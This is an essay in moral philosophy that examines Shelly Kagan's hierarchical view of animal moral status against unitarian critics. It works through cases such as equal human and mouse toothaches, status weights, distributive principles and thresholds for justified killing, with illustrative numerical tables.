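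A better reply is that one capacity can legitimately matter in two ways. A woman's ability to make plans increases what she would lose in prison. It also helps give her the right to refuse an operation that would be good for her. We can count her ability both times because we have a separate reason for each conclusion. DeGrazia and Millum themselves think that awareness of one's own future both makes death a greater loss and grounds rights. So the hierarchy theorist may use a capacity twice, if there is a separate reason for the status weight. That reason would have to explain why a toothache matters more in someone who can make plans, even when the ability to plan doesn't make the tooth hurt more.

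If the human and the animal are in equal pain, their stakes are the same, so the human's capacities can affect the result only through the status weight. The charge of double counting then no longer applies, and a unitarian who objects to the weight has to argue that those capacities are irrelevant to how much pain matters.

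## Does a mouse's pain count for less when it is exactly as bad as a human's?

Kagan asks readers to imagine that a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, and he thinks it is more important to relieve the human's. Lloyd (2021) notes in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* that Jean Kazez made a similar argument before him. Brouwer and van der Deijl report that Kagan judges more generally that it is better to help a person than an animal when both have the same amount of welfare at stake. If he is right, unitarians cannot explain this in their usual way, by saying that the human has more to lose.

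Kagan's main argument against unitarianism is about how welfare is distributed, and some readers don't think distribution matters. The judgment about equal stakes gives those readers a separate reason to accept hierarchy. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A human and a mouse each face one unit of pain, and a unit of pain lowers the welfare of whoever feels it by one unit.
2. A bystander can spare only one of them and would always spare the human.
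3. Either this preference is unjustified, or some difference between the human and the mouse justifies it.
4. The amounts of welfare at stake can't justify it, because they are equal.
5. So if the preference is justified, a unit of a mouse's welfare matters less than a unit of a human's.

The example stipulates that the mouse and the human lose equal amounts of welfare, so objecting that pain reduces a mouse's welfare less changes the example. A better objection is that loyalty to other humans, rather than higher moral status, might justify the preference. A unitarian could also dismiss the preference as prejudice. Both replies accept that people prefer the human when the stakes are equal. Lloyd, a unitarian, doubts that the toothache example shows even this, because he doubts that people who consider it are thinking of equal stakes.

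### What equal toothaches leave unequal

Lloyd agrees with Kagan that we should almost certainly treat the human's toothache rather than the mouse's. Humans make friends, acquire knowledge and express themselves in ways that mice can't, and they do these things badly with a toothache. So the human loses more than the mouse, even if the two toothaches hurt equally. McMahan calls this the opportunity cost of suffering.

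McMahan mentions two other ways in which the same suffering can be worse for a person. It can damage the rest of her life, as sexual abuse in childhood sometimes does. Her understanding of its cause can also make it worse. Someone who thinks her headache is a sign of a brain tumor will suffer more than someone who blames last night's wine. Brouwer and van der Deijl add that humans remember past suffering and anticipate future suffering much more than mice do. A person's pain also often upsets other people, whose distress counts too.

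Suppose that each toothache involves 10 units of pain. With invented numbers for everything else, the comparison might look like this.

| | Human | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| The pain itself | 10 | 10 |
| Dreading it beforehand | 2 | 0 |
| Remembering it afterwards | 1 | 0 |
| Worrying about what it means | 1 | 0 |
| Activities it spoils | 4 | 1 |
| Distress it causes others | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 11 |

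A unitarian who compares 20 with 11 will treat the human while giving the mouse's welfare equal weight. Any one of these extra losses would be enough to break the tie, and so would doubt about the mouse's pain. Someone who thinks the mouse is equally likely to feel 2 units of pain or 10 will expect it to feel 6, and will favor the human even if she ignores every other row.

These extra effects don't always favor the human. Selter, in *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, a review of Kagan's book, suggests that some animals may suffer more than people do from the same painful treatment, because the animals can't look beyond the present moment or understand that the treatment will help them. A person having a tooth drilled knows that the dentist will stop in a few minutes, but a dog at the vet doesn't know that its treatment will end.

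Kagan knows that equal pains needn't mean equal stakes, so he also states his judgment in terms of welfare. But it is hard to imagine a case in which the human and the mouse lose the same amount of welfare. In the table, the human loses 18 units, leaving out the distress to others, and the mouse loses 11. Equalizing the stakes would mean raising the mouse's pain from 10 units to 17, so that its tooth hurt 70 percent more than the human's. A reader who pictures two equal toothaches has therefore not pictured equal stakes. Lloyd quotes Kagan's admission that he finds it "impossible to construct a case" in which we could be completely confident that the stakes are the same.

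Kagan can tell readers to assume that the mouse's pain is exactly as bad as the human's, but this may not change their intuitions. Many people are frightened on the glass floor of a tall tower even though they know that the glass will hold. Similarly, someone can accept for the sake of argument that the mouse has as much at stake and still react to it as she would to an ordinary mouse. Experiments that describe a human and an animal as equal have the same problem.

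### Can anyone compare the two pains?

Doubts about how much a mouse feels would matter less if scientists could measure mouse and human pain on the same scale. Rethink Priorities, which studies how to compare welfare across species, distinguishes the intensity of an experience at a given moment from its duration. A pain twice as intense as another could add up to the same total if it lasted half as long. The equal-pain case avoids this complication by making the two pains equal in both intensity and duration.

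Outside thought experiments, someone has to estimate how intense an animal's pain is. In another report in the same series, Rethink Priorities outlines a way to compare how much welfare different animals are capable of. Researchers would identify the characteristics that matter, find measurable proxies for them, and decide how important each proxy is. They would then search the scientific literature to score each species. At every step, they would also estimate their uncertainty. Rethink Priorities estimates that the work would take between 5,000 and 7,000 person-hours, or roughly three or four years for one full-time researcher.

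The results would depend heavily on how the researchers weighted the proxies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mouse scores 0.9 of the human value for its reactions to injury and 0.2 for the complexity of its brain. The mouse's overall score is 0.76 if reactions to injury get 80 percent of the weight, but 0.34 if brain complexity does. Researchers can check a proxy for human pain against people's descriptions of their pain, but they can't check the mouse's scores this way because mice can't describe theirs.

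Better estimates of how much mice can feel would help us decide what to do about actual mice, but they wouldn't settle the dispute between Kagan and the unitarians. A score of 0.34 would affect our estimate of the mouse's stake. Whether to multiply that stake by a status weight is a moral question that would remain open even if we could measure a mouse's pain perfectly.

### A stubbed toe

Lloyd tries to meet Kagan's difficulty by choosing a pain too brief to have other effects. A human and a dog each stub a toe, and it hurts them equally. The human was walking along doing nothing in particular, so the pain interrupts no work. Neither expected the pain, so neither dreaded it. It fades quickly, and both forget it at once.

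Lloyd's intuition is that the human's pain is no more important than the dog's. If the dog's pain were slightly worse, he would rather prevent it. Kagan shared this reaction when Lloyd first described the case. He later wrote to Lloyd that he was inclined to think the human's pain counts for more, but that this intuition was weaker than the one he had about the toothaches.

If the extra losses were producing the intuition about toothaches, we would expect it to weaken once Lloyd removed them. But it could also weaken because a stubbed toe matters so little. If the dog's status weight is 0.3, a toothache of 10 units counts as 10 for the human and 3 for the dog, a difference of 7. A stubbed toe of 1 unit counts as 1 for the human and 0.3 for the dog, a difference of only 0.7, which a hierarchy theorist might hardly notice. But this weight can't explain Lloyd's willingness to help the dog if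 its pain is slightly worse, because the dog's pain would have to be more than three times as bad before we should prevent it instead of the human's.

Lloyd concedes that some hierarchical views could fit his reaction. A hierarchy theorist could say that status makes no difference to harms below a certain level of severity, though Lloyd suggests that this would be ad hoc. He also describes a formula in which a number slightly above 1 is raised to the power of the pain multiplied by the status weight:

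badness = (1 + ε)^(status weight × pain)

If ε is 0.05 and the dog's weight is 0.3, a pain of 1 unit has a nearly equal badness in the human (1.05) and the dog (about 1.01). At 100 units, the badness is about 132 in the human and about 4 in the dog.

This formula helps the hierarchy theorist less than it seems to. It assigns a badness of 1 even to someone who feels no pain, so we have to subtract 1 to get the good done by preventing a pain. Preventing the human's stubbed toe then does 0.05 units of good, more than three times the roughly 0.015 units from preventing the dog's. The human's would still take priority if the dog's pain were slightly worse. Someone who shares Lloyd's intuition needs a view that gives small pains nearly equal weight in humans and dogs, and would have to explain why a dog's pain loses weight as it gets worse.

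### The villain and the art lover

Brouwer and van der Deijl remove memory from the comparison in another way. In their case, a villain makes us divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, and both will forget it as soon as it ends. They ask why the human's capacity to appreciate fine art should matter.

An art lover who breaks her leg may miss an exhibition, and then her love of art makes the injury worse for her. But the villain has fixed the amount of pain, and if the pain is also brief and unexpected, she will miss nothing, so her love of art can't make it any worse for her. A hierarchy theorist who thinks her love of art still gives us a reason to spare her must therefore explain how else it matters.

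A fact about someone can affect how much their pain counts without changing how it feels. McMahan notes that Kagan gives desert as an example. Suppose an arsonist has burned both himself and his neighbor, their burns hurt equally, and a nurse has one dose of painkiller. Many people would want the nurse to treat the neighbor because the arsonist is to blame. So Brouwer and van der Deijl can't assume that only facts about how the pain feels are relevant.

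In the arsonist's case, though, we can explain why the extra fact matters. He caused his own pain and his neighbor's. It is much harder to explain why an ability to enjoy paintings should matter. Lloyd expects even people drawn to hierarchy to be less comfortable giving weight to someone's cognitive capacities than to how long a harm lasts, or to whether someone is worse off than others through no fault of her own.

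Fine art is also easy to dismiss as a reason to give human pain more weight. A hierarchy theorist would do better to choose self-awareness, since a person understands that the pain is happening to her and a mouse may not. But if this understanding makes her suffer more, the two pains are not equally bad. If it doesn't, the hierarchy theorist still has to explain why it gives her a stronger claim to relief.

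### Does it matter who is suffering?

McMahan offers an explanation based on imagined beings he calls unconnected individuals, who feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears. Nothing in their minds links one moment of their lives to the next. He thinks some very simple animals may be like this, although his argument requires only that such beings are possible.

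McMahan believes that these beings are replaceable, so it would make no difference if one of them painlessly ceased to exist and an exact duplicate had the same pleasant experiences in its place. The pain of an unconnected individual is still bad, and we have a reason to stop it for that individual's own sake. But the individual is little more than the place where the pain occurs, whereas a person is much more than that. He finds it hard to believe that our reason to avoid hurting a person is no stronger than our reason to avoid causing equivalent suffering in one of these beings.

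On McMahan's view, we have two reasons to relieve a person's suffering: the suffering is bad, and the person matters. Suppose that an unconnected individual's suffering has a badness of 100 and a person's has a badness of 90. If the person's status doubles the strength of our reason to help, that reason has a strength of 180, compared with 100 for the unconnected individual, so we should help the person even though the person is suffering less. McMahan doubts that status adds a fixed amount to the strength of our reason. That would be strange, because a person's status would then add as much to our reason to prevent a pinprick as to our reason to prevent torture.

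Kagan gives persons a weight of 1 and animals a fraction of that. McMahan would rather give unconnected individuals a weight of 1 and persons a higher one, so that nobody's suffering counts for less than its actual badness. But weights of 2 and 1 lead to the same choices between a person and an animal as weights of 1 and 0.5, and McMahan acknowledges that Kagan could adopt the higher numbers.

McMahan's unconnected individual has no desires, so it can't want its pain to stop. McMahan specifies that it experiences the pain as aversive, but readers may find it hard to believe that it could suffer as much as a person who is desperate for relief. If so, they may favor the person because they think the person is suffering more.

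McMahan's judgment about unconnected individuals also doesn't directly extend to mice, because he says that all adult mammals have memories, beliefs and desires that connect different parts of their lives, and that such animals matter in themselves. We could accept his judgment and still hold that suffering counts fully in every being whose life is connected in this way. To show that a mouse's pain counts for less than a human's, McMahan must also claim that beings can matter in themselves to different degrees, and that these degrees affect how much their suffering matters.

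McMahan isn't sure about this claim, partly because of his own experience with kidney stones. The pain was sometimes so extreme that it seemed to fill his consciousness and left no room for thought. He thinks a dog or a chimpanzee could have an almost identical experience. If he and such an animal were both in this kind of pain and a stranger could relieve only one of them, he thinks the stranger ought to relieve him. If the stranger instead flipped a coin and the animal won, McMahan could complain that the stranger should have shown some partiality to another person, or that the pain kept him from more valuable things than it kept the animal from. But he doubts that he could honestly say the stranger should have favored him because of his higher moral status.

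This is striking because McMahan believes that some beings have a higher moral status than others. He describes a 20-year-old who will die without an organ transplant. Surgeons could take the organ from a young pig that would otherwise live for another ten years, or from a terminally ill man with only a few days left who refuses to consent. The pig has more to lose, but McMahan thinks that the surgeons ought to kill the pig, and that the man's higher status best explains why. But when he considers severe pain instead of killing, he loses most of his confidence that status matters.

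An argument about consistency draws McMahan back toward hierarchy. Death is bad mainly because it prevents someone from having a good life, while suffering is bad in itself. He finds it implausible that status should strengthen our reasons not to deprive someone of future goods but have no effect on our reasons not to make that individual suffer.

But McMahan points out that intuitions about killing are unusual. Most people think it is as wrong to murder a 50-year-old as a 30-year-old, although the younger victim usually loses far more. Yet they think it is much worse to cause someone intense pain for twenty hours than for ten seconds. Since the size of the harm matters so differently for killing and for causing pain, status might matter differently too. DeGrazia and Millum's account of rights would also explain why the surgeons may not kill the dying man, and it doesn't require his pain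 to count for more than the pig's.

McMahan is inclined to think that an animal's suffering matters less than a person's equivalent suffering, but he finds it hard to believe that it matters *much* less. He admits that this leaves him with an "uncomfortable sense that much remains to be understood".

### The price of a low status weight

Suppose Kagan is right that it is better to relieve the human when the pains and everything else are equal. The mouse's status weight could still be 0.1 or 0.99. It could even be exactly 1, meaning that a unit of pain counts the same whoever feels it, if being human matters only as a tie-breaker. Someone who held this view would agree with Kagan and treat the human when each faces 10 units of pain, but would treat the mouse if it faced 10.1.

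We learn more by keeping the human's pain the same and making the mouse's worse. At a status weight of 0.1, sparing a human one unit of pain is as important as sparing a mouse ten. Suppose a human will have a toothache for one minute, a mouse will have an equally intense one for nine minutes, and we can prevent only one of them. If nothing else is at stake, a weight of 0.1 implies that we should help the human and let the mouse suffer nine times as long. At a weight of 0.8, we should help the mouse if its toothache would last more than a minute and a quarter.

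| Mouse's status weight | Mouse pain that balances 1 unit of human pain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 |

McMahan's view that animals' suffering can't matter much less than humans' fits a weight like 0.8 far better than one like 0.1. Lloyd's reaction to the stubbed toes implies a weight very close to 1, at least for dogs and small pains. Someone who uses the equal-pain case to defend a weight of 0.1 has to be confident that we should help the human even when the mouse's pain is nine times as bad, which is much harder to accept than Kagan's original judgment.

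### What "pain is pain" leaves open

Singer holds that how bad a pain is depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts, and that pains of the same intensity and duration are "equally bad, whether felt by humans or ...". Brouwer and van der Deijl quote this as a more precise version of the slogan "pain is pain".

But "equally bad" can mean that two pains are equally bad for the individuals who feel them, or that we have equally strong reasons to relieve them. Kagan accepts the first about the two toothaches, since he stipulates that they are equally painful, but he denies the second. When Ouyang (2024) writes in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* that the badness of a pain depends on who feels it if hierarchy is true, "badness" has to mean how much the pain matters morally. The slogan seems obviously true as a claim about how pain feels, but it conflicts with hierarchy only as a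 claim about how much pain matters.

In a passage quoted by BioEdge (2025), Kagan notes that Singer calls it mere prejudice to think that human pain is more important to avoid than equally long and intense animal pain, and asks what the argument for that claim is. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer replies that Kagan has misconstrued both his argument and the principle of equal consideration. Singer had argued that we discount animals' interests merely because they aren't human, and that this bias is in important respects like racism and sexism.

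That is a good argument against anyone who discounts a mouse's pain because of its species. It is weaker against Kagan, who bases status on psychological capacities and would give the poetry-writing retriever the same weight as a human. Singer grants that Kagan's alternative isn't speciesist. To reject it, he also needs to show that psychological capacities are irrelevant to how much a given pain matters. DeGrazia asked rhetorically how intelligence or sensitivity could be relevant. Many people will find his question persuasive, but they are also relying on an intuition, about a general principle rather than a particular human and mouse.

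A unitarian who keeps Singer's principle has to give up Kagan's judgment about equal stakes. If the human and the mouse have the same amount to lose, she must be willing to flip a coin. If the mouse has slightly more to lose, she must help the mouse and leave the human in pain. She can soften this by pointing out that humans usually have more to lose, so in most real cases of toothache she should still help the human. She can add that the coin flip may seem wrong because readers are counting losses she has told them to leave out.

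Hierarchy theorists must deny that the importance of relieving a pain depends only on how bad it is for the one who feels it. They must say which other facts about the sufferer matter, and accept that a mouse can be in worse pain than a human and still have a weaker claim to relief. These are small concessions if the status weight is close to 1, but a weight that close gives humans very little extra protection.

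## If mice counted equally, would we owe them most of our help?

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism is about distribution, and it begins with inequality among people. In an example of Kagan's that Crummett describes, men are extremely well off and women extremely badly off. Many of us would rather give a benefit to the women than a slightly larger one to the men.

Kagan considers four principles that would explain this preference. Egalitarians think it is bad when some individuals are much worse off than others. Prioritarians think a benefit does more good the worse off the recipient is. Sufficientarians think it is urgent to bring everyone up to a decent level of welfare, but not to raise anyone above that level. A desert principle requires welfare to match what individuals deserve, so equally deserving individuals should fare equally well.

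If mice have the same status as humans, these principles should apply to both in the same way. Even a thriving mouse has far less welfare than a typical human, and it has done nothing to deserve this. So each of the four principles implies that we should put mice ahead of most humans. We would have to shift resources from people to mice, snakes, birds and frogs, for instance by "leaving expensive cheeses around for the mice to eat". Kagan finds this absurd, but he is confident that some principle of distribution is correct, so he rejects unitarianism.

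Unitarians who care only about total welfare can ignore this argument, but they must then accept that the gap between the men and the women is not bad in itself. Other unitarians could deny that a thriving mouse is much worse off than a thriving human, but they usually rely on that difference to explain why we should save the drowning human.

### The contented dog

Brouwer and van der Deijl credit earlier versions of the argument to McMahan and to Peter Vallentyne's *Of Mice and Men* (2005). In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), McMahan asked whether society owes special compensation to people born with severe cognitive disabilities because their welfare is low. If low welfare were enough to justify compensation, we would owe it to most animals too, and McMahan thought nobody believes this. His explanation was that an individual can have little welfare without being badly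 off. A typical human adult with no more welfare than a contented dog would be very badly off, but the dog may be flourishing.

McMahan used the word "fortune" for how an individual's welfare compares with an appropriate standard. He used an imaginary chimpanzee to argue that this standard should not be what is normal for the species. Scientists give the chimpanzee the mind of a ten-year-old child, and some years later brain damage reduces its mind to that of an ordinary chimpanzee. It now does as well as other chimpanzees, yet its condition seems unfortunate.

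McMahan tentatively preferred to compare an individual's welfare with what its own highest capacities would allow, including capacities it was born with the potential to develop. By this standard, a normal dog isn't badly off. A person born with a severe cognitive disability isn't necessarily badly off either, which McMahan admitted is hard to reconcile with common sense.

Measuring fortune helps with priority and sufficiency, because those principles favor individuals who are badly off. But egalitarians object to large gaps in welfare even when nobody is badly off. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you’re an egalitarian, how come you’re a speciesist?*, Vallentyne gave the name "Problematic Conclusion" to the claim that equality requires large transfers from humans to animals, and he suggested avoiding it by equalizing fortune instead of welfare. Suppose a human has 100 units of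 welfare out of a possible 200, and a mouse has 5 out of a possible 10. Both have half of their possible welfare, so their fortune is equal, and on this view we don't owe the mouse a transfer.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre post objects that this would also weaken the claims of people with severe cognitive disabilities. If such a person could reach at most 20 units, she would need only 10 to be as fortunate as the human with 100.

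Comparing welfare with capacity can also favor the mouse. One unit is a tenth of the most welfare this mouse could have, but only a two-hundredth of the human's maximum. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, tentatively proposes that even a small benefit can compete with saving a human life if it is large relative to the recipient's capacity for welfare. He concludes that, in principle, enough benefits to animals with very little capacity could outweigh a human life. He also thinks fairness supports this conclusion, because charities can nearly always use more money to save human lives. If human lives always came first, we would almost never help such animals, however many we could help and however cheaply.

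### How Kagan adjusts the principles

Kagan avoids the conclusion about the cheeses by changing the principles of distribution to take account of status. He doesn't restrict the principles to people because, if distribution matters for people, he sees no reason why it should "suddenly become utterly irrelevant" for animals.

The change is easiest to see with sufficiency. Suppose a decent human life requires 50 units of welfare. If the same standard applies to mice, a mouse with 5 units falls short by 45. Kagan thinks the standard depends on psychological capacities, so a decent life for a mouse might require only 4 units, in which case this mouse has enough. A mouse with 3 units would then fall short by only 1, while a human with 3 would fall short by 47. Kagan suggests similar changes to the other principles. For example, people may deserve more welfare than mice simply because they are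 people.

Suppose that a human has 100 units of welfare and a mouse has 5. A simple prioritarian formula divides each gain by the welfare the recipient already has. A gain of 1 for the mouse then has a value of 1/5, or 0.20, and a gain of 10 for the human has a value of 10/100, or 0.10. On this formula, we should help the mouse, although the human would gain ten times as much. We should help the human only if she would gain more than 20 units, since a gain of 20 for her also has a value of 0.20.

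One way to adjust this formula is to divide each individual's welfare by a status weight before judging how badly off they are. If the mouse's weight is 0.05, its 5 units count as 100, so by this measure it is no worse off than the human.

| Benefit | Value without adjustment | Value after adjusting for status |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse gains 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Human gains 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Human gains 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

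The adjustment removes the mouse's priority without giving the human any, since a gain of 1 now has a value of 0.01 for either of them. If they had equally bad toothaches and nothing else were at stake, we should flip a coin, as a unitarian who ignores distribution would. To favor the human, Kagan has to discount the mouse's welfare further.

Kagan does defend such a discount. Sebo notes that Kagan argues first that people have stronger distributive claims than animals, and then that people's welfare also carries more weight. But the second claim needs its own support, such as Kagan's judgment about equal stakes. The argument from distribution alone shows at most that we should use a lower standard to decide whether a mouse is badly off. We can accept that and still think a mouse's pain matters as much as an equal human pain.

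### Malaria nets and expensive cheese

Unitarians can also accept an unadjusted principle of distribution and deny that it requires us to spend most of our resources on mice. Brouwer and van der Deijl compare spending $10 on a malaria net for a person with spending it on an expensive cheese for a mouse. The person is better off to begin with, but the net may do her so much more good that a prioritarian should still buy it. In the example above, a prioritarian should buy the net if it gives the person 30 units and the cheese gives the mouse 1.

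Kagan replies that humans have more to gain only because they typically have more welfare, which is the inequality we should correct under the distributive principles. Brouwer and van der Deijl answer that prioritarians care about the size of a benefit as well as how badly off the recipient is. Which matters more in a given case depends on how much extra weight prioritarians give to the worse off. Egalitarians can say something similar if they value both equality and total welfare.

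This reply assumes that $10 helps only one mouse. If it buys enough cheese for two, and each gains 1 unit, the cheese has a value of 0.40, more than the net's 0.30. O'Brien argues in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that some species convert resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do, and suggests that mice may be one of them. His argument assumes that only pleasure and pain affect welfare, and it concerns how much welfare a whole population could get from the same resources. But if feeding mice is also an efficient way to produce welfare, even a unitarian who ignores distribution might have to buy the cheese.

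Brouwer and van der Deijl concede that their reply may not work for sufficiency. If everyone needs 50 units for a decent life, a human with 100 has no urgent claim to more, however much she would gain. A mouse with 5 units would still have an urgent claim no matter how much cheese we gave it.

Another reply is that some humans are worse off than any mouse. The capacities that allow humans to flourish may also allow them to suffer more. Perhaps a torture victim has a welfare of −50, while a mouse can't fall below −5. (The formula above doesn't work for negative numbers, but any prioritarian would help the torture victim first.) This reply justifies giving priority to the humans in the worst condition, but not to poor people whose lives are still well worth living. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre post, most animals, on farms and in the wild, have lives that are worse than nothing. If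 that is true, many of them are worse off than those poor people.

Brouwer and van der Deijl also doubt that we can do much for mice. Leaving cheese around might disturb their habitat, and protecting mice from predators could harm other animals. We can't greatly extend their lives, and they can't tell us what they would like. If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, our duties to mice may be modest even if mice count equally. Kagan himself admits that we may not be able to do much for them.

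We can do much more for farmed animals. Lohmar mentions fish, shrimp and insects, whose living conditions farmers could greatly improve. Kagan's view is demanding here too, since he thinks it will probably require us at least to become vegetarians. Sebo thinks any reasonable hierarchical view should make animal suffering a moral priority, because there is so much of it, humans cause a lot of it, and we could prevent much of it without greatly reducing our own quality of life. So Kagan and the unitarians may disagree less in practice about farms than about how much help we owe wild mice that nobody is mistreating.

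### Does unitarianism demand too much?

Brouwer and van der Deijl read Kagan as objecting that unitarianism demands too much of us. The objection is surprising coming from Kagan, because his first book, *The Limits of Morality*, defended consequentialism, the view that we ought to do whatever has the best results, against the same objection. He argued that morality requires us to promote the good, that we fail to do so, and that we should change how we live. "What we must not do—is deny our failure," he wrote. A unitarian can likewise say that we fail to give mice the help we owe them and should not deny it.

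But Kagan can object to the conclusion about mice without claiming that we would have to give too much. A woman who already gives half her income to poor people could give the same amount to mice instead at no extra cost. If the conclusion still seems absurd in her case, the reason must be that the money would go to the wrong recipients.

Crummett also thinks the argument works best if it isn't about sacrifice. Kagan finds it "impossible to take seriously" the idea that inequality between mice and people is objectionable in itself. If unitarianism implies that it is, that implication remains even though cheese does mice little good. Whenever we could benefit a mouse or a comfortable human by the same amount, we would have a strong reason to choose the mouse. The unitarian can't appeal to the malaria net here, because the two benefits are equal.

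### Elves and Greenland sharks

Sebo accepts the unitarian results that Kagan finds absurd and claims "few if any of us" will find acceptable. He doesn't trust the contrary intuition. He thinks we underestimate both animals' capacities and how much animals matter, partly because counting them equally would force us to change how we live. He doesn't think we can correct for this by raising our estimate of their importance, since we would use the same biased intuitions to decide how far to raise it. He would rely more on general principles and less on reactions to simple cases. Elmore replies that Kagan may have overcome this bias even if it is widespread, and that people who work in animal ethics may have biases of their own.

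According to Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, if the organization's research put animals on a par with humans, utilitarianism would probably require a massive shift of resources toward animals, especially fish and invertebrates. Rethink Priorities does not think such a result would be enough to show a mistake in its methods.

Crummett objects that Kagan's own view also has implications that seem absurd. In fantasy stories, elves live for centuries while humans live about 80 years. Elves and humans have similar minds, so on Kagan's view they have roughly the same status. But humans get much less out of life, so equality, priority and desert would all require favoring humans heavily over elves. People who enjoy these stories don't think elves owe humans this. An elven philosopher could then copy Kagan's argument and conclude that humans must have a lower status than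 elves.

Crummett thinks we accept the gap because it is natural. We would object if elves lived longer only because society gave them resources it denied to humans. Egalitarians disagree about whether it matters that a disadvantage is natural. Luck egalitarians object to disadvantages beyond a person's control, including natural ones. Social egalitarians, such as Elizabeth Anderson, object to inequalities connected to oppression. Anderson recalls that John Rawls was appalled by the sympathetic portrayal of Salieri in the film *Amadeus*, where the composer feels wronged by Mozart's greater natural talent.

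Crummett argues that Kagan faces a problem whether or not natural inequalities are objectionable. If they are not, the gap between humans and mice is unobjectionable even if humans and mice have equal status. If they are, we are wrong to be untroubled by the elves, and we may be making the same mistake about mice.

He makes the same argument with real animals. Greenland sharks live an estimated three to five hundred years, and mice only a year or two. Suppose their minds are about equally complex. If a zookeeper could improve either the sharks' tank or the mice's enclosure, and the sharks would benefit much more, few people would think the mice's shorter lives gave her a strong reason to choose them. Kagan can't explain this by giving mice a lower status than sharks, because status depends on psychological capacities and theirs are about equal. He could say that all animals have weak distributive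 claims, but Crummett doubts that these claims could be so weak. A mouse's intense suffering still seems serious even if it matters less than a human's, so a huge gap between mice and sharks should seem at least fairly objectionable.

Sufficiency might help Kagan avoid this problem, since perhaps humans, elves, mice and sharks can all have good enough lives. But Crummett points out that what we judge good enough depends on how long members of a species normally live. If we were elves, we would think that an elf who died at 80 had been deprived of a decent life, yet we don't think this about a human who dies at 80. On Kagan's view, the same standard should apply to both because their minds are similar, so at least one of these judgments must be wrong.

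Crummett's explanation doesn't fit every case, because natural disadvantages often do trouble us. McMahan gives the example of people who are born blind, and says many of us find such inequalities objectionable even though nobody caused them. Perhaps we are troubled because a blind person lacks something most humans have, whereas a human who dies at 80 has had a full human lifespan. McMahan's chimpanzee may show that what is normal for a species is the wrong standard, but people still seem to use it. If they do, that would explain why they are untroubled by the gaps between humans and elves, mice and sharks, and humans and mice, whether or not they think one species matters more than another.

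## Why does it seem easier to justify harming an animal than a human for the greater good?

In a rescue, whoever is left behind dies of a danger that the rescuer didn't create. Killing someone who would otherwise have lived is harder to justify, even when it saves others. Most people think it's wrong to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops a runaway train that would have killed five people. They seem less troubled by a farmer who kills a few pigs with swine flu to save the rest of the herd.

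Philosophers who believe in a right not to be killed disagree about whether it can ever be overridden. Absolutists think we may not kill one innocent person however many others this would save. Others think the right can be overridden once the number saved reaches a threshold, which is higher for a stronger right. On their view, it is wrong to kill one person to save five, or even fifty, but permissible to save some larger number, perhaps a thousand.

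In *Shelly Kagan, How to Count Animals More or Less*, Michaelson writes that Kagan thinks it takes far less good to justify killing a mouse than killing a human. To use invented numbers, we might have to save a thousand lives to justify killing one human, but only five to justify killing one mouse. As with the toothaches, Kagan argues that either this preference for humans is unjustified or a mouse's claim not to be killed is weaker than a human's.

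### Whose lives does the killing save?

A mouse and a human could have equally strong rights not to be killed even if the threshold for justifiably killing the mouse is lower. Suppose that a human loses 1,000 units of welfare by dying and a mouse loses 5, and that both have the same right, which gives way only when a killing prevents a thousand times as much harm as it causes. Killing a human must then prevent a loss of 1,000,000 units, which means saving a thousand humans. Killing a mouse must prevent a loss of only 5,000 units, so saving five humans is enough. A unitarian can therefore accept Kagan's lower threshold for the mouse when the lives saved are human.

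When killing a mouse would save other mice, the same right permits it only if at least a thousand are saved. Giving mice a low status weight doesn't reduce this number, because the weight applies to both the mouse killed and the mice saved. Anyone who thinks we may kill one mouse to save five others therefore needs another explanation, such as that mice have a weaker right not to be killed.

### Tom and the deer

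Kagan also discusses Tom, a castaway who will starve unless he kills and eats a deer. Kagan thinks Tom may do it, even though the deer would probably have lived much longer than its meat will keep Tom alive. Elmore explains that a unitarian who believes in rights seemingly must forbid this. If the deer's right is absolute, nothing can justify killing it. If the right has the same threshold as a human's, saving Tom is not nearly enough to justify killing the deer, since he certainly may not kill and eat another castaway.

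Unitarians who reject rights and just add up welfare may also have to forbid Tom from killing deer for food. Suppose that each deer has six years left at 10 units of welfare a year, that its meat lasts Tom two months, and that Tom's life contains 50 units a year. In a year he kills six deer, which lose a total of 360 units, and he gains 50. If nobody ever rescues him, the deer's loss exceeds his gain by the same amount every year.

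Hierarchy doesn't automatically justify Tom in eating the deer. With a status weight of 0.2, their losses still count as 72 units, more than his 50. The weight would have to be below about 0.14, or Tom would need a special permission to put his own life first. A unitarian who adds up welfare could reach the same result by discounting the deer's losses, as McMahan does, because deer have a weak psychological connection to their future. Readers who imagine Tom waiting for a ship are imagining a much easier case. If the ship will arrive after a year and he will then live another 40 years, eating the six deer gains him more than 2,000 units, and even a unitarian who counts their losses in full would let him do it.

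Michaelson doubts that we should rely on the verdict about Tom. Kagan himself has argued against appealing to common sense in moral theory, and until recently common sense held that animals don't matter. Michaelson objects that Kagan never explains when such appeals are legitimate. He also points out that Kagan gives no way to work out how much more humans matter than mice, so we can't say how far apart the two thresholds should be.

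### Equal rights, weaker rights or no rights

One response to these cases is to accept that animals have the same rights as people and that Tom must starve. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum reject equal rights because of a more ordinary case. Rodents that probably carry infectious diseases have invaded a house where two children live, and every nonlethal way of removing the rodents has failed. They think the parents may kill the rodents, which would be hard to justify if rodents had a right not to be sacrificed for the greater good. They add that if insects turned out to be sentient, equal rights would make it a serious question whether we may swat a mosquito.

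A defender of equal rights could answer that the rodents threaten the children, and that people may sometimes kill in self-defense even when the attacker is innocent. That answer doesn't apply to Tom's case, because his deer threatens nobody. It may not justify killing the rodents either, since few of us would allow the parents to kill a houseguest who had an infectious disease and couldn't be moved.

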